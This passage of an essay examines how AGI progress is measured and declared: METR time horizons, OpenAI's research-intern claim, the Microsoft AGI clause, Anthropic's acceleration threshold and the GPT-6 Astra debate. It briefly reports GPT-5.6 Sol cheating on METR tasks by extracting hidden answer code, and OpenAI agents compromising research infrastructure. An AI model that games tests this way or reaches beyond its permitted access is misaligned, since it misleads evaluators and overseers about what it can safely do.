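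OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Checking whether a system meets this definition requires measuring how long the tasks would take a skilled researcher and how often the system succeeds at them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known method. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how it works:

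1. The researchers collected 170 tasks, most of them in software. One takes three seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script), another takes 56 minutes (writing a program to convert data), and the longest take many hours.
2. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, and researchers estimated the length when they had no such times.
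3. Each AI system attempted every task about eight times, and software graded each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each system's results.

The formula for the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

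tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. The curve through those two points has a gentle slope (β is about 0.8) and gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation of why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, where minutes measure how long the work would take a human. If it has an 80% chance of getting through one stretch of work, its chance of getting through three stretches of that length is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon.

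Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are only a quarter to a sixth as long as those it completes half the time. Part of the reason may be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system that can't do some short tasks at all will have trouble reaching 80% at any length. Ord had noted that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

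A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the system works alone, which is usually much shorter. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear instructions and automatic grading, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can do half of all two-hour jobs.

### The 2026 figures

The newest systems are nearly beyond what the test can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had expected the best system to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks then in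 the test take people that long.

Cheating makes the figures even less certain. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert lists the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the testers exclude runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

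*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

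### From one hour to one month

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, so going from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes about 7.4 doublings.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At seven months each | At four months each |
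|---|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | **7.4** | **52 months** | **30 months** |
| 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 3.8 | 27 months | 15 months |
| 5.3 hours (its lower limit) | 5.0 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 66 hours (its upper limit) | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, so the first row gives a date between August 2027 and June 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

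This calculation assumes that the trend will continue well beyond the tasks anyone has measured, and that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the second assumption fails for shorter tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

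It also assumes that succeeding half the time is enough. If the work needs 80% success, the horizon has to be four to six times longer, which adds 14 to 18 months at the slower pace and 8 to 10 at the faster one.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the dates by about eight months at the slower pace.

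Finally, the "month" is how long the task would take a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor 167 hours might therefore take an experienced employee only 9 to 33. Even if every assumption holds, the resulting system could finish half of these month-long software tasks, which is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

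### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal, according to its own measurements. By mid-August, the typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments and asking colleagues for less technical help.

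Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published its own assessment. Most of the figures also measure how much researchers use AI, and a team can spend $600 a day on an assistant whose work it often discards. OpenAI did say that success rates had risen, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with "under human direction", although the definition doesn't set a required success rate.

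OpenAI published more data on November 18. The first two rows below show how often agents finished research tasks without help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from drawing METR's curve through the middle of the two length bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
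| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are not much to fit a curve to, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work by October. Still, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents succeeded at more long tasks but were not much more reliable on short ones. On the October curve, an agent would finish a three-day task without help about 17% of the time.

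The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. He compares OpenAI's 80% horizon, which his figures put at about 12 minutes, with one of 26.7 hours, 133 times as long. He is right that real work is much harder for AI than METR's tidy tasks. But the 26.7 hours is an estimate based on scores from Epoch AI's index of general capability, not a METR measurement. Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible, as Naam acknowledges, and these would lower the 80% horizon most.

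OpenAI's second goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, looks much harder on this evidence. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 23 hours by then. An assistant with that horizon would finish half of its three-day tasks without help, which sounds more like the intern. OpenAI also reported that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. If agents did 80% of the research instantly and people still did the other 20%, research would go at most five times as fast.

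The pace could increase if AI speeds up research, as the plan intends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's systems have been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of this, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such a speed-up. But when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

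### Could the project handle success?

A project can have a realistic plan for building AGI and still be unprepared for what happens if the plan works. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Yudkowsky lists what he thinks a project needs to handle success safely:

- leaders who can be trusted with control of the system
- the ability to keep dangerous research secret
- strong security against theft and spying
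- a commitment to the common good
- a habit of looking for ways the system's goals could go wrong
- enough resources to stay at the front of the field

Only the resources also help a project reach AGI. The others could slow it down, so a funder who judges a plan by its speed may prefer a less careful team.

OpenAI's experience shows why this is a separate question. In July 2026 it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused some training for two weeks. In September it wrote that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems keep building better successors. It has promised to slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough, but it hasn't published a test that would let outsiders tell when it should.

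Yudkowsky's call for secrecy also conflicts with outside checking. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. If Anthropic is right, publishing the evidence could make the race more dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind them.

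## What happens when a claim, a contract or a policy depends on AGI?

Most people who argue about whether AGI has arrived lose nothing if they are wrong. But until April 2026, a declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Anthropic's safety policy has a narrower trigger. The company takes on extra commitments once AI helps double the pace of its progress.

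### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the resulting clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

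To apply the charter's definition, someone has to list the kinds of work, value them and decide how many amount to "most". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out that the value of work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. That value also changes as machines improve. If AI translates documents for a few cents each, people may spend so little on translation that it hardly counts as economically valuable work.

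At first OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Outsiders could have checked whether the board had made a declaration, but not whether the declaration was correct. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it would have recovered rights it had licensed to Microsoft.

The two companies later set a financial threshold for AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

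The profit threshold made sense as a commercial term, because it let Microsoft earn its return before its rights lapsed. It was a poor definition of AGI, because Apple makes about $100 billion in profit every year, mostly from phones, while a laboratory that built a general intelligence and gave it away would make nothing. The threshold was also harder to check than it looks, because it depended on whether the systems were able to generate the profits. Accountants could agree on what OpenAI had earned and still disagree about what its systems could earn.

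In October 2025 the companies brought in outside judges. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Several things depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other developers through its cloud service, lasted until AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
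- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so it already stood to lose less from a declaration of AGI than before.

A panel settles who checks the claim, but its members still need criteria. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name the experts, describe a test or say how sure they had to be. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but they didn't publish it. The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the announced terms gave Microsoft's customers and competitors no way to ask for a ruling.

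On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license, now non-exclusive, would run through 2032. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone.

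| Terms | What triggered the change | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | A declaration by OpenAI's board | Whether the board had declared AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Past profits, if OpenAI published them, but not future ones |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by experts | Whether the experts had agreed, but not by what standard |
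| April 2026 | Dates in 2030 and 2032, and a cap on payments | The dates |

The last version is the easiest to check because its terms don't depend on AGI. The change doesn't prove that a workable definition was impossible, since the companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty, and OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell its products through other cloud providers. The timing was fortunate for both companies, because four months later OpenAI's president said publicly that he thought AGI was here, and under the October terms Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether he was speaking for OpenAI.

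### A threshold for faster research

The safety threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, concerns the speed of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which resembles Nilsson's employment test with a single employer. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to this.

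The other way has several conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
2. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
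4. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

A company's measured speedup depends on the baseline. If the company progressed 20% faster than its average in its best earlier period and now moves at twice its average pace, it is only 1.67 times as fast as it was in that period.

An earlier version of the wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified it after readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a rough model to show how much the two differ. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling the labor makes algorithms improve about 41% faster (a factor of the square root of two). Overall progress also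 comes from using more computing power for training, so if algorithms account for half to two-thirds of the total, overall progress speeds up by only 21% to 28%.

Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labor by about four to nine to double overall progress. She thinks the figure may now be nearer ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times. The agreement between the two figures is weak support for either, because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

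### What METR estimated

METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons, had unusually good access to Anthropic's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

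Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth in the previous 18 months.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | **1.9 times** (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
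| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The interval runs from well below two to well above it, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

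*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration. If the main estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, raising the pace to 1.72 times the old one by itself. A policy that required AI alone to double the pace would therefore be harder to trigger than Anthropic's, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration. METR was more confident that growth in training computing power did not explain the change.

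*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR cautioned it might be overstating its findings, because the acceleration may apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration. It also understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

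METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

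That criticism is fair because nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so 1.97 and 2.03 are in practice the same result. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't.

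### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its planned sale of shares. In the first version, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its estimates on November 5, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and she hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

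On November 10, Anthropic stated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the future models it expected, not on anything it had seen its current models do. The day before, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

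Anthropic has a good reason to let expectations count. Benchmark scores show a faster trend late, because researchers first have to do the work, train a model and test it. A company that waits for two clear data points may start its precautions a year after it needed them.

However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation as they can check a score, because the company didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of material it couldn't share includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic could have made its expectation testable without revealing any methods, for example by predicting that its index would rise at least twice as fast as the baseline over the next twelve months. If the index then rose only 1.3 times as fast, outsiders could tell that the forecast was wrong.

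If Anthropic declares too early that the threshold has been reached, it takes on safety work before it has to, which is better than doing so too late. The declaration may also help Anthropic commercially, because investors may like to hear that a company's progress is speeding up. But US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such documents, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful.

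Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, which it describes as "ambitious but achievable". Under the current policy, it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for insider threats, including from AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and further risk reports with outside review. Anthropic lists stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

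Anthropic has since proposed ways for the public to follow the pace of AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures. If other companies published the same figures, outsiders could compare the companies without first agreeing on what AGI means.

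### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back on about this time as the moment when AGI was created, and thought it "might be about this model". He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. In a separate interview he was more direct, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

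Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that AI companies use, so he had an interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. Brockman's words at the briefing are much harder to test than Huang's, because he described a feeling that it is "not unreasonable" to have, and such a feeling can't be wrong.

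OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". If the term is as poorly defined as he says, OpenAI's president can't have told anyone much by using it.

On September 10 the AGI Society, the organization that grew out of Goertzel's community, looked for Astra's results on many tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including the imitation game, the coffee test and the ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted.

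It found some gaps in the evidence. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can originate something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Those results are reasonable evidence because Astra is probably better than its predecessors at most things, but they aren't results for Astra.

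The scores that OpenAI did report for Astra vary widely:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through a text command line) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These percentages are relevant to Brockman's point about computers, though they aren't on the same scale. Astra failed more than a quarter of the computer-use tasks, so its speed would help an office only with the tasks it can finish.

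Many people also connected Astra with a much more famous result. Within days of these claims, OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check, which is a separate and considerable achievement.

The distinction matters in judging Huang's claim, which was about Astra. A company with one system that proves theorems and another that operates spreadsheets doesn't have one system that does both, which is why Metaculus required a single system. The internal model may well be better than Astra at nearly everything. If so, OpenAI would have a stronger claim to AGI than the one Huang made, but outsiders couldn't test it.

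### The case that AGI has arrived

Seven months before Astra, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature commentary that machines already had general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*). They reasoned that we can't observe general intelligence directly in other people, so we infer it from what they can do across many subjects. They thought we should judge machines by the same evidence.

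They then rejected several requirements that people often add. In their view, general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, because people make mistakes and misremember things, and it doesn't have to cover every subject, because no person's does. It also doesn't have to work as a human mind does or exceed the best people. Without these requirements, they argued, language models that pass exams, write working programs, converse in many languages and help with research have shown enough to count as generally intelligent. They answered the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that severe paralysis doesn't take away a person's general intelligence.

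Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google gives an earlier date. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he and Peter Norvig had already argued this in 2023. Developers train a language model on one task, predicting text, but predicting it well requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. People can ask the model to do an open-ended range of things nobody trained it to do. Like Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from skill, so the first large language models could be general without being very good.

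This case is strong against anyone who sets a standard that ordinary people would fail. It has become stronger since February, because Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games efficiently (though its score depended on its harness). The case is weaker where it infers a wide range of abilities from a wide range of subjects. Law and biology exams cover different subjects, but both require written answers to clear questions within a short time.

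### The case that it hasn't

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he fully expects people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra can't. Kelly and colleagues' easy questions give him some support, since even a later version of Astra got a few wrong. But the human volunteers got more wrong, so occasional silly mistakes alone can't rule out general intelligence.

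Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects to how models get their abilities. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn better from much less text. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning. Chen and colleagues answer that we should judge a system by the ability it ends up with. That is the right way to judge what a system can do today, but Bach's point matters when predicting how well it will cope with work nobody has written about.

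Goertzel has used Astra and says that everything it does is something he could do himself, but more slowly. That doesn't count against Astra being AGI, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet most definitions. His more serious complaint is that it lacks a creative spark, but to make that testable he would have to describe a result that would change his mind.

Based on the public evidence, Johnson does not believe Astra is AGI, because nobody has a definition stable enough to judge it against. Her argument applies equally to a confident denial that Astra is AGI. It shows that Brockman and Huang hadn't supported their claim, but not that the claim was false.

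The best evidence against the claim comes from long, loosely defined work. The leading models did much worse than professionals on Epoch AI's own research tasks and on paid freelance projects. Nobody has shown that any of these systems can learn a job over several months and then do it with little help, as an average office worker does.

Current models come close to human breadth on short tasks given in text or pictures, and they far exceed most people on many of them. The public evidence favors skeptics who doubt that models can learn over weeks or finish ordinary projects. Someone whose definition of AGI requires only ability on short tasks can reasonably say that AGI has arrived, provided they state that definition.

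### If the effects come decades later

Some critics think the question isn't worth settling. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that reaching any particular level of capability won't have sudden effects. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the first test in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, and three weeks later one destroyed a city. A company that announces AGI gives businesses and governments no comparable information about what to do next.

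Their reason is that people take a long time to put a new technology to use. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but productivity in American factories rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around small electric motors. If AI spreads in a similar way, its effects will depend on training, regulation and the redesign of jobs, and the date of the invention will matter little. Critics could define AGI by its economic effects instead, but then nobody could recognize it until years after someone had built it.

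The history of electricity is a weaker guide to a company that uses its own product. Anthropic can use a better model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a hospital or a bank to change its procedures. METR's estimate suggests that this has already had a large effect within about a year. But the relevant milestone is the speed of research, which METR could estimate without deciding whether any model was AGI.

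People who want to keep AGI as a long-term target can also give up on an arrival date. Legislators can plan for AI that does most of people's cognitive work even though no single model will mark the change, just as a town can prepare for an aging population without naming the day it becomes old. But people who take this position concede that an announcement of AGI should not trigger anything, such as a contract clause or a policy.

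### Specific goals or adaptable specialists

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to choose specific goals. They warn that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. It also lets a project postpone hard decisions about what to build and for whom, because "general" seems to cover every use. They call this postponement *generality debt*. They want the field to pursue many different goals, chosen with help from people in more disciplines and communities.

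A hospital that wants fewer prescription errors does better to ask for that than to ask for AGI, and the history of AGI projects is good evidence for this.

A list of specific goals can leave out whatever nobody thought to ask for. Deep Blue met a specific goal and could do little else. Burnell and colleagues started from general intelligence and worked down, which is how they noticed that several mental faculties had no good tests. A laboratory that chose its goals from customers' requests might never have looked for a test of whether a model can detect its own uncertainty. A general target helps researchers find such gaps, as long as they then write a specific goal for each one.

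In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI as the target. They argue that people aren't really general, since evolution fitted us for a limited set of tasks, so "everything a human can do" is an odd measure of generality. They would aim instead for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important we do, and can also fill gaps where we have no skill. Such systems would specialize, and researchers would judge them by how quickly they learn a new skill.

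Learning speed is a better basis for a milestone than the word "general", because testers can choose a skill and time how long a system takes to learn it. Specialization also has clear successes, such as AlphaFold. But a system that can learn any important human skill already meets the usual definition of AGI, which includes what a system can learn to do. The proposal therefore changes the method and raises the standard more than it changes the direction. Someone also has to decide which skills are "important", and the phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter has the same problem.

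Specialist systems also have a mixed record, since general language models have overtaken them in fields such as translation. A small business owner who has to read a lease, calm an angry customer and fix a spreadsheet may prefer one assistant that does all three reasonably well to three specialists that each need separate instructions.

### A word that people will always dispute

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as democracy and art. People who disagree about these concepts can each give good reasons, and no further fact would settle the matter, because they use the same word to express approval of something complicated but value different parts of it. Blili-Hamelin and two colleagues made a similar point about AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), where they found incompatible values behind its many definitions.

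AGI fits Gallie's description fairly well. Agüera y Arcas emphasizes breadth, Bach emphasizes efficient learning, and OpenAI's charter emphasizes paid work. Someone who cares most about efficient learning has no reason to change their view when a model earns more money. If this is right, researchers will never agree on a definition, so waiting for them to do so is a mistake.

Gallie thought that competition between rival uses of such words could improve all of them, as when critics of a democracy push it to let more people vote. He therefore didn't conclude that people should stop using the words. The dispute over AGI has had some of this effect. Chollet created ARC-AGI because he was dissatisfied with tests of skill, and complaints about missing human comparisons led to Burnell and colleagues' plan for collecting them. Researchers would have had less reason to answer one another if each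 had worked toward a private goal.

People can also agree on what a contested word means for one purpose. Marcus and Brundage disagree on most questions about AGI, but they agreed on ten tasks, a date and a way to choose judges. Microsoft and OpenAI needed this kind of agreement more than philosophers do, because if they had left the meaning of AGI open, one company would have lost revenue or rights whenever the other's definition won.
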